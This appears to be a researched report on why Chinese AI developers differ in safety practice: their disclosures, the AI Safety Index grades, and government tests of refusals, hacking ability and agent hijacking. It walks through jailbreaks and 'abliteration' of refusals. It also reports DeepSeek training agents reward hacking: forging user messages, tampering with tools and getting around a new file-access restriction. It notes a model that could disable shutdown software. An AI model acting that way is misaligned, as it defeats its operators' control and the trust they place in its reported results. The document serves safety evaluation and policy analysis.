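# Why Chinese AI Developers Differ in Their Safety Practices

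## The developers and what a safety posture consists of

China's leading AI developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and offer them to users at home and abroad. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models. The best known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. All eight work under the same national rules. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must complete a filing, a registration that includes a safety assessment, with the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). But the companies differ in what they test, what they publish, how their models respond to dangerous requests and how they release their most capable systems.

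In 2026, Z.ai and DeepSeek differed in how soon they released a new model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it did so because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September with the weights online from the start, under a licence that allows commercial use, according to Franzen's launch report for VentureBeat (2026).

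The other pair is odder, because the two companies took much the same precaution but only one released its weights. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that it could release the weights, Constantin reported in October in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). In November Alibaba removed data aimed at attack skills from the training of Qwen4-Max but kept the weights closed anyway, Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

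### The eight companies

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model caused the chip maker Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any company on the US stock market had before. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Moonshot and MiniMax are also start-ups, and observers count them among China's AI "tigers". The other four were internet giants long before they trained language models. Alibaba's Qwen family became the most downloaded in the world on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in September 2025. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Baidu's chief executive was among the loudest Chinese advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5.

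An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The usual alternative is a paid application programming interface (API), through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

| Developer | Flagship or model family, late 2026 | How outsiders get it | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | Weights, paid API, consumer app | API fees, but no conventional business model |
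| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November) | Paid API and Alibaba's own apps; weights closed | E-commerce and cloud computing |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August) | Weights, paid API, coding subscription | Model services for businesses, subscriptions |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Weights, paid API, consumer apps | Subscriptions and API fees |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series | Weights, paid API, consumer apps | Consumer apps and API fees |
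| ByteDance | Doubao family | Consumer app, paid API; some other models open | Advertising |
| Tencent | Hy4 (November) | Consumer app, paid API; some earlier models open | Games and advertising |
| Baidu | Ernie family | Consumer app, paid API; Ernie 4.5 open | Search advertising |

DeepSeek's flagship, V4.1-Flash, is the smallest model in a new family, but DeepSeek (2026) reported that it beat the larger V4-Pro. On 14 September, the company began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro is ready. An update followed on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

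The income column matters because a developer's sources of income affect how much it would lose in a scandal over a dangerous model. Such a scandal would threaten most of Moonshot's business but only a small part of Tencent's. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), a collection of impressions from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, reports that text chatbots earn little inside China and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. It attributes DeepSeek's valuation to the company's standing as a national champion and the expectation that the state will back it.

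A company's size also affects what it can choose to release. Meinhardt and colleagues observed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship model because they have less computing power, while Alibaba can use its own cloud to support many models of different sizes. Alibaba can therefore keep its best model closed and still be a major open-weight developer. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that the small and medium Qwen4 models would have open weights. Moonshot has no comparable second tier of new models to open in place of its flagship.

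### Five observable parts

A developer's safety posture is what it does about the risks of its models. Postures are hard to compare by budget because companies almost never publish what they spend on guardrails, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. This spending is mixed in with other costs in their accounts. Engineers who clean training data are research staff, the computers that run safety tests also run ordinary ones, and the people who review flagged conversations may work for a general moderation department. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, since the same money could pay for blocking political jokes or for testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

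Outsiders have to judge a developer's safety posture by its visible conduct, which has five parts: pre-release testing, safeguards, disclosure, release decisions and internal responsibility.

Moonshot's handling of K3.1 Pro gives an unusually clear picture of pre-release testing. The company compared a version trained with the hacking material to the version it meant to release, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. According to Constantin, the first solved 90.5% of the tasks and the second 81%. This comparison is about as close as any developer has come to publishing how much capability a safeguard removes. The drop of 9.5 percentage points is smaller than the phrase "cut its hacking skills" suggests. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. All three figures come from Moonshot itself.

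Developers can add safeguards at several points. Alibaba announced two for Qwen4-Max. It said it had selected training data to keep material on finding and fixing flaws and drop material on attacking, and had added extra safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An announcement like this establishes that a safeguard exists, but testing is needed to determine how well it works.

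Disclosure covers what a developer puts in writing, mainly in the model card, which describes a model and any tests the developer ran on it. Some companies also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find one. Cornelißen noted that in the "Emergent Cyber Capability" section of the model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The previous model scored 24.4. This disclosure is candid and also good advertising, because customers for a service that scans code for vulnerabilities want a model that is good at finding them. Z.ai launched such a service alongside the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

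Release decisions seem the easiest part of a safety posture to observe, since weights are either online or not, but the reasons behind them are much less clear. Z.ai waited fourteen days to release its weights, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying a release for safety reasons. Moonshot also released its weights about twelve days after the model, on a schedule it had announced at launch. Without the companies' explanations, the two delays would look nearly the same.

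It is also unclear how restricted GLM-5.3 was in the meantime. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* described a limited release to trusted partners, but *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use it. If the second account is right, Z.ai delayed copying of the model much more than use of it.

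When Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, it returned to its usual practice for the Max line. Qwen3.8-Max, released with open weights in August 2026, was the first Max model to have public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. The closed release therefore looks like a sharp turn towards caution only when compared with Qwen3.8-Max alone. Lab leaders who spoke to Graylin and colleagues in July, before either release, attributed Alibaba's preference for keeping certain models closed to business reasons.

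Internal responsibility means who inside the company answers for safety, and whether that person or team can delay a launch. This is the hardest part to see from outside, because a named safety committee may never have stopped anything, and a company without one may still have a cautious founder.

### One request, two copies of the same model

A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. A system-level safeguard is a filter, classifier or account check that the company runs on its own servers, and it is not part of the download.

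Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a working program to break into a hospital's unpatched server. On a hosted service with a full set of safeguards, an input filter checks the request first. This filter is often a small model that sorts incoming text into allowed and forbidden. The filter flags the request, the user gets a stock refusal, and the main model never runs.

The user tries again and presents the request as a classroom exercise. This time the filter lets it through to the main model. The developer has trained that model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals, so it will probably refuse. The user then tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the model begins to produce the code. An output filter checks the text as it appears and cuts it off. This filter can catch what the first one missed, because attack code is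 recognizable even when the request sounded innocent. Meanwhile the account has collected several flags in a few minutes, and the company can slow it down, suspend it or refer it to a human reviewer.

The same person can also download the model's weights and run them on a few rented servers. The input filter, output filter and account system remain on the developer's machines, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse. The user can try one jailbreak after another with nobody watching, or weaken the refusals by retraining the model on a few examples of compliance.

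Some invented numbers give a feel for the difference. Say that the input filter misses one disguised request in five, the trained refusal fails one time in ten, and the output filter misses one harmful answer in five. If the three fail independently, the hosted chatbot gives harmful help in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004 of attempts, or one in 250. The downloaded copy gives it in one attempt in ten. If the company suspends the account after ten attempts, the user of the hosted chatbot has about a 4% chance of ever succeeding. Ten attempts on the downloaded copy succeed at least once with a probability of about 65%, and there is no reason to stop at ten. (Real layers don't fail independently, since a disguise that gets past one filter often gets past the next, so the hosted chatbot would do somewhat worse than this.)

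GLM-5.3 went through this change. In August, Z.ai described three protections for it: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two are system-level, so only the effects of the training could be included in the weights that went online on 28 August.

In a middle case, another company hosts an open-weight model and decides which filters to run. DeepSeek seems to be providing for this. It offers application APIs to people building their own chatbots, including one for "model safety" alongside those for web search and speech recognition (DeepSeek, 2026). Builders can presumably choose whether to use it.

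### Content safety, frontier risk and the word *anquan*

The hospital example concerns frontier risk, meaning severe harm from advanced capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of human control over an AI system. Chinese generative AI rules mainly address content safety, which is the control of unlawful, politically forbidden or otherwise prohibited output. The national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks for developers to guard against, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project. Some would be familiar to a safety team anywhere, but violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list.

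Filters and refusal training serve either purpose, so a company can be strict about one kind of output and lax about the other. Companies can also differ on content safety itself, despite the shared standard. In 2025 Colville asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 replied with set phrases about the government's care for ethnic cultures and recommended nothing. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes and added official talking points. One question to three models is weak evidence for ranking the companies. The DeepSeek reply is more informative because Colville reached the model through an outside provider, OpenRouter, rather than DeepSeek's own app. The app's filters can hardly explain the reply, so the most likely source is the model's own training, which would mean that political limits, too, can be passed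 on with the weights.

The two kinds of safety are easy to confuse because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (protection from accidents and harm) and "security" (protection from attackers or threats to the state). Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, and its English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". A Chinese company that reports heavy investment in *anquan* may mean tests for bioweapons knowledge, defences against hackers, or a larger team of censors.

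In practice it has mostly meant the last of these. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that the working definition was security and control of information, with little attention to weapons and almost none in the labs to loss of control. Graylin and colleagues also found that the labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research goal of their own. These are impressions from conversations at one conference, and Paul Triolo, a co-author, left it thinking that the narrow meaning was starting to widen. Events over the next four months support his view at least on cyberattacks, since Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba each announced a precaution in that area that was unrelated to political content. Press reports of the three announcements did not mention loss of control.

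## What each company publishes and promises about safety

The companies' own technical documents contain less about frontier risk than the announcements of late 2026 might suggest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing in Chinese across several types of document, including 527 reports, 51 news stories and 29 technical texts. But as of early June, DeepSeek had not mentioned any test of whether V4 could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, according to the evidence behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the index twice a year to grade AI companies.

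The institute's staff recorded what three Chinese companies and, for comparison, three Western ones had disclosed about testing their flagship models for dangerous capabilities.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | No details of any evaluation | 43.2% on CyberGym, as a capability score |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | No mention | No mention |
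| Mistral Large 3 | No mention | No mention |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | Five kinds of test, no risk level | Two benchmarks, no risk level |
| Meta Muse Spark | "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Moderate |

Meta's entry shows how a risk evaluation connects a test result to a decision about release. Meta tested several versions of Muse Spark, including one without the training to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. It concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards. That put Muse Spark at "high risk" on Meta's own scale. Meta then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model. Meta wrote down a threshold, a result and a consequence, though one can doubt its judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable. Z.ai gave only a result,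 its score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. The institute noted that this score had nothing to do with risk assessment.

### Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax

Z.ai kept to this pattern in August. Its model card for GLM-5.3 includes scores on 16 benchmarks, three of which measure hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, about twice GLM-5's score from earlier in the year, though the set-ups may differ and Z.ai put no time limit on GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

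Another benchmark on the card, PostTrainBench, measures how well an AI agent can improve a second model by training it. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. Anthropic treats progress in this area as a possible danger, because AI that does AI research could advance its own development faster than people can check it. Z.ai's card presents the score only as another good result. The card has no refusal rates, no jailbreak tests and no account of the safeguards that Z.ai described elsewhere that month.

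Z.ai published scores for rival models alongside its own. The August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, just behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3. So the lack of a cyber risk assessment in a developer's documents doesn't mean its model is bad at hacking.

Alibaba disclosed no dangerous-capability tests for Qwen 3.5 Max, but the index's reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. They credited the company with properly handling an incident in which an Alibaba agent took actions without permission. The Future of Life Institute also described two layers of safety work at Alibaba, in the Qwen team and the company's security team.

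Moonshot has tested both whether its models comply with harmful requests and whether they have dangerous abilities. In its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, it used an automated attack tool on K2 and on rival open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The tool sent plain requests, disguised requests and jailbreaks spread over several turns, on topics that included chemical and biological weapons. This measured only compliance, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. Moonshot's October comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material tested ability, which makes its results harder to dismiss, but it covered only cyberattacks.

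MiniMax's January 2025 report on MiniMax-01 described how the company scored answers for harmlessness during training. The criteria included legal compliance, so this work is closer to content safety than to frontier risk.

### DeepSeek on R1 and on agents that cheat

DeepSeek has published more about safety than its V4 documents suggest. In September 2025, eight months after R1 came out, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the model, with a long safety evaluation in the supplementary material. DeepSeek compared R1 with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on public safety benchmarks. It then ran tests with its own questions, in dozens of languages, and with a collection of jailbreaks. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and rated the hosted service higher because it adds a risk control system.

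DeepSeek also explained that the system uses a keyword list to pick out suspicious conversations, which another DeepSeek model, V3, then reviews against written safety rules. The evaluation openly reported some of R1's weaknesses. Jailbreaks made unsafe answers much more common, and R1 lost marks on one benchmark because it would write out copyrighted song lyrics. But the tests mostly measured bias and willingness to answer harmful questions, and did not measure how much R1 could help a novice with a weapons project.

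According to *Nature*'s own news report on the paper, DeepSeek added details about safety in response to the referees' comments. This suggests that the company can write a safety evaluation and does so when someone with leverage asks.

A year later, apparently without being asked, DeepSeek described a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat during training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the company trains agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, and a single unit of the system creates about three million sandboxes on a typical day. When an agent finishes, a program checks the work, for example by running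 tests on the code. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned a pass, including cheating.

Some of DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's files for leftover answers, tried to forge messages from the user or tampered with the tools that ran their commands. Others searched the network for existing solutions. After engineers restricted access to the relevant files, one agent tried to reach them through an obscure feature of the file system. The attempt damaged the file system's records and forced it to shut down.

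DeepSeek's remedy is a set of access rules. Agents cannot read certain files or use certain communication channels, even with administrator rights inside the sandbox, and each task comes with a list of permitted network services. Huang and colleagues wrote that these controls address only part of the problem. The paper's experiments measure speed and memory use but don't test the controls, so there is no figure for how much cheating the controls stopped.

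DeepSeek's paper is about computing infrastructure, and it treats all this as a threat to valid training results and stable machines. Someone worried about loss of control would probably see the file-system incident as an example of a frontier risk, since the agent was working around a restriction that its operators had just imposed.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, described a more aggressive approach in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its engineers wrote training examples based on cases of reward hacking and added them at an earlier stage of training. They also removed leaked solutions from the coding tasks, including later entries in Git's record of code changes. Then they had a "hack agent" attack the tasks and fixed the flaws it found until it could no longer find a way to cheat.

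However, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) says that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi made public had leaks in the same Git logs. Both accounts could be true if the public environments differ from the ones Xiaomi trained on, or if the hack agent was not very good. The count also needs checking, because CMLKevin and Sun gave no details of it and want to audit such environments for Chinese labs. Outsiders could make this complaint only because Xiaomi published its environments.

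### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The index grades nine companies on this sort of evidence, using 37 indicators in six domains. Its evidence runs up to 3 June 2026, so it predates GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max. The seven reviewers included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades, and each domain grade is the average of the reviewers' grades.

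| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.65 (F) | 0.47 (F) | 0.33 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
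| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

Anthropic, which scored highest, is included for comparison. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta scored between Anthropic and Z.ai, so all three Chinese companies scored below the top four American ones.

Z.ai's lead over Alibaba is 0.01, too small to be meaningful. Converting the letter grades in the table back into points and averaging them puts Alibaba ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. The institute presumably averaged unrounded marks, in which case an F can represent a score above zero. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

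DeepSeek's lower score is harder to dismiss. The index says that the rating of each of the three Chinese companies "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Regulation may well explain what the companies have in common, but it cannot explain why Z.ai scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek under the same rules.

Judging by the letter grades, about half of the gap between DeepSeek's score and those of Z.ai and Alibaba comes from the current harms category. That grade depends largely on outside safety benchmarks, where DeepSeek's models did worse. Most of the rest comes from safety frameworks, where reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek's lower score is therefore only partly due to its having documented less about safety.

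Companies outside China also received low marks. Mistral, the leading AI company in Europe, came last. It has not published a framework and did not answer the survey, and reviewers described its leaders as dismissive of frontier risk. xAI, in the United States, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba even though it has published a framework and some risk tests. Its F for current harms followed reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of people, including minors.

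The index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. It ranks only three of China's eight best-known developers, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek is unusually weak among them or fairly typical.

### What the companies have promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the international benchmark for safety promises. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, define the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do as a model approached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a framework setting this out by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

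Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, joined later.

The AI *anquan* pledge of December 2024 was the domestic counterpart. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that tests models, announced it. The 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Singer found some of the wording identical to the Seoul text.

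The Chinese pledge goes further than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure security, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But it doesn't share their focus on red lines and on what happens when a model crosses one, so a company can do all the red-teaming in the pledge, find something alarming, and still release the model without breaking its word. Singer's suggested explanation was that Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and didn't want to seem to be overregulating the industry again after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

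In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish safety frameworks. According to the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published a safety framework as of July 2026.

Sources conflict on whether Z.ai has published a safety framework. A Future of Life Institute evidence sheet from late 2025 recorded that Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments and that its framework "is published", with implementation in progress. The later July index says the company has no published framework. The index is more likely to be right, because it repeats the point in several places and Z.ai had a chance to correct the record when it answered the survey. If so, Z.ai has missed the Seoul deadline by well over a year, as has Mistral, another signatory.

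The best Chinese example of a published framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that is not one of the eight companies. It released the framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

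The follow-up report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also covers attempts to reduce the risks. To test manipulation, researchers measured how far a model could shift opinions, and their countermeasures cut that score by up to 62.36% without reducing the model's general capabilities. They had less success with agents that start to misbehave as they work, for example by reward hacking or reusing tools unsafely. Reminding an agent to behave safely gave only superficial protection. This is relevant to DeepSeek, whose access rules at least do not depend on the agent's compliance.

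The laboratory's framework shows that a Chinese institution can publicly set red lines. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do, because the laboratory doesn't depend on a flagship chatbot whose launch a red line might delay.

### Publication, safety and Western expectations

This evidence may reflect what companies publish more than how careful they are. A company might test a great deal and publish nothing, or publish impressive safety documents despite being careless. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because it relies mainly on public information, it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

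Publishing a safety framework is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safer model. xAI published one and still had the Grok scandal. DeepSeek had not published one when a Chinese safety group tested its latest model in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

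Publication gives outsiders something to check. They can hold Meta to its published thresholds, but DeepSeek has published none. They can also compare Xiaomi's account of its training environments with the environments themselves. The index's current-harms grade is therefore the best one for judging how a company's models behave, while the other grades are better evidence of how far the company has exposed itself to criticism.

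Another objection is that the index applies Western expectations. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a CAICT report found that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. Model cards also leave out some testing done outside the companies. CAICT published the results of security assessments of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that it has since invited companies to register for a new round.

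The institute tried to allow for such differences. It gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and acknowledged that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments because they deal with their regulators through other channels. Even so, some indicators are poorly suited to Chinese companies. One is whether a company has reported to the G7, which China does not belong to, and another is whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

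The objection is much weaker for risk assessment, where all three companies received an F. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control as dangers and recommends regular testing, although no binding national rule requires tests for frontier risks. A draft standard in Shanghai includes malicious software, deception and self-replication among the capabilities to watch for. DeepSeek had also promised, in a Chinese document backed by a government ministry, to look for severe threats and be open about what its models can do.

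## What independent tests find in the models

Outsiders can run tests that a developer has not published, and open weights make this easier. The most detailed public examination of a Chinese company's safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the United States government body that evaluates advanced AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a model released in June, two months before GLM-5.3. CAISI measured what GLM-5.2 could do and what it would refuse to do, and compared it with DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and several American models.

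### Requests with and without a stated purpose

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each a single message that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Some asked for attack ideas, others for attack code, sabotage or ways around common defences. CAISI sent the requests as written and then with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. It recorded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail the response contained, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

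GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, perhaps because disguising a request to get past a model's refusals also makes it harder for the model to answer well.

CAISI then tried ten tasks with no stated harmful purpose. They came from ExploitBench, the attack-building benchmark that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. In each task, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It has to build the most powerful attack it can, working as an agent for up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

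So GLM-5.2 refuses users who state a criminal purpose but helps those who leave it out. This has some merit, because defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. Since many hacking tasks have legitimate uses, CAISI gave each of its 30 requests an explicit bad purpose. But a real attacker doesn't have to reveal a purpose such as attacking a hospital.

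The result also helps to reconcile CAISI's findings with a harsher verdict from SaferAI, a safety non-profit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it. Those tasks may have been more like the exploit tasks than like the 30 openly malicious requests, most of which were refused, but the article gives few details of the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. That is a strong safeguard, but it presumably also hinders people with a legitimate reason to do the same work.

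CAISI tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer would have hurt a model's score as much as a working protocol.

The last group of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. CAISI built a simulated office and planted attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks available to it hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to find new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. CAISI called it only "potentially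 more robust", which seems right, because the tailored attacks covered just one malicious task and one hiding place.

Resistance to hijacking mainly protects the customer, so a company that sells agents to businesses has an obvious commercial reason to work on it. Refusing dangerous biology questions protects everyone else. GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking is therefore weak evidence about how Z.ai regards weapons risks.

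### Downloaded weights against hosted services

CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding filters, as they would run for someone who had downloaded the weights. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, with the filters an ordinary customer would meet, including topic-specific classifiers where the companies use them.

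The mismatch could account for a large difference. With the invented failure rates in that example, the same model would give harmful help 25 times as often when downloaded as when hosted. In its own evaluation of R1, DeepSeek likewise rated the hosted service safer than the bare model.

CAISI explained its set-up in an appendix and warned that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. Testing downloaded copies is reasonable for a government worried about misuse. An attacker can choose to use a downloaded copy, and the test measures how much help they would get by prompting alone. If anything, it underestimates the danger, because CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. A user with the weights can remove them, for example by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal activity that produces refusals.

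But the comparison cannot show that Z.ai trains its models to refuse less than Anthropic or OpenAI does. When an American model failed to answer a biology question, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the exchange. To separate the effects of training and filters, a tester would have to run each model with the filters on and with them off. CAISI used American models with the companies' filters switched off for its capability tests, but it reported no biology refusal rates for those versions. The comparison also cannot show how Z.ai's own chatbot would have handled the questions.

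Comparisons among the Chinese models avoid this problem because CAISI ran all three without filters. GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 is therefore more useful for explaining differences among Chinese companies than its gap with the American models. The comparison is still not perfectly fair, because GLM-5.2 was newer than DeepSeek V4, and Moonshot replaced K2.6 with Kimi K3 in the same month as CAISI's report.

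Comparing Chinese models will become harder as more companies keep their best models closed. Testers can reach Alibaba's Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's servers and any filters it runs there. If Qwen4-Max refused more requests than a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, they couldn't tell whether Alibaba had trained its model more carefully or its filters had blocked the requests. The same problem applies to the Doubao models that ByteDance offers only as a service.

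### Later tests of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 may be a partial exception to this mismatch. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model. The weights were still due for release, so the testers presumably used a hosted copy. They said the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, but did not say whether Moonshot's filters were on. Whatever safeguards were active did not stop K3 from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks.

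K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark gives partial credit for each step towards a full attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing. K3 never reached that last and most serious step in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2% overall. The eight-point gap between K3 and GLM-5.2 is probably real, but small differences on this benchmark mean little. CAISI's own report that month gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%.

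The two agencies also asked K3 to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Strongest American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

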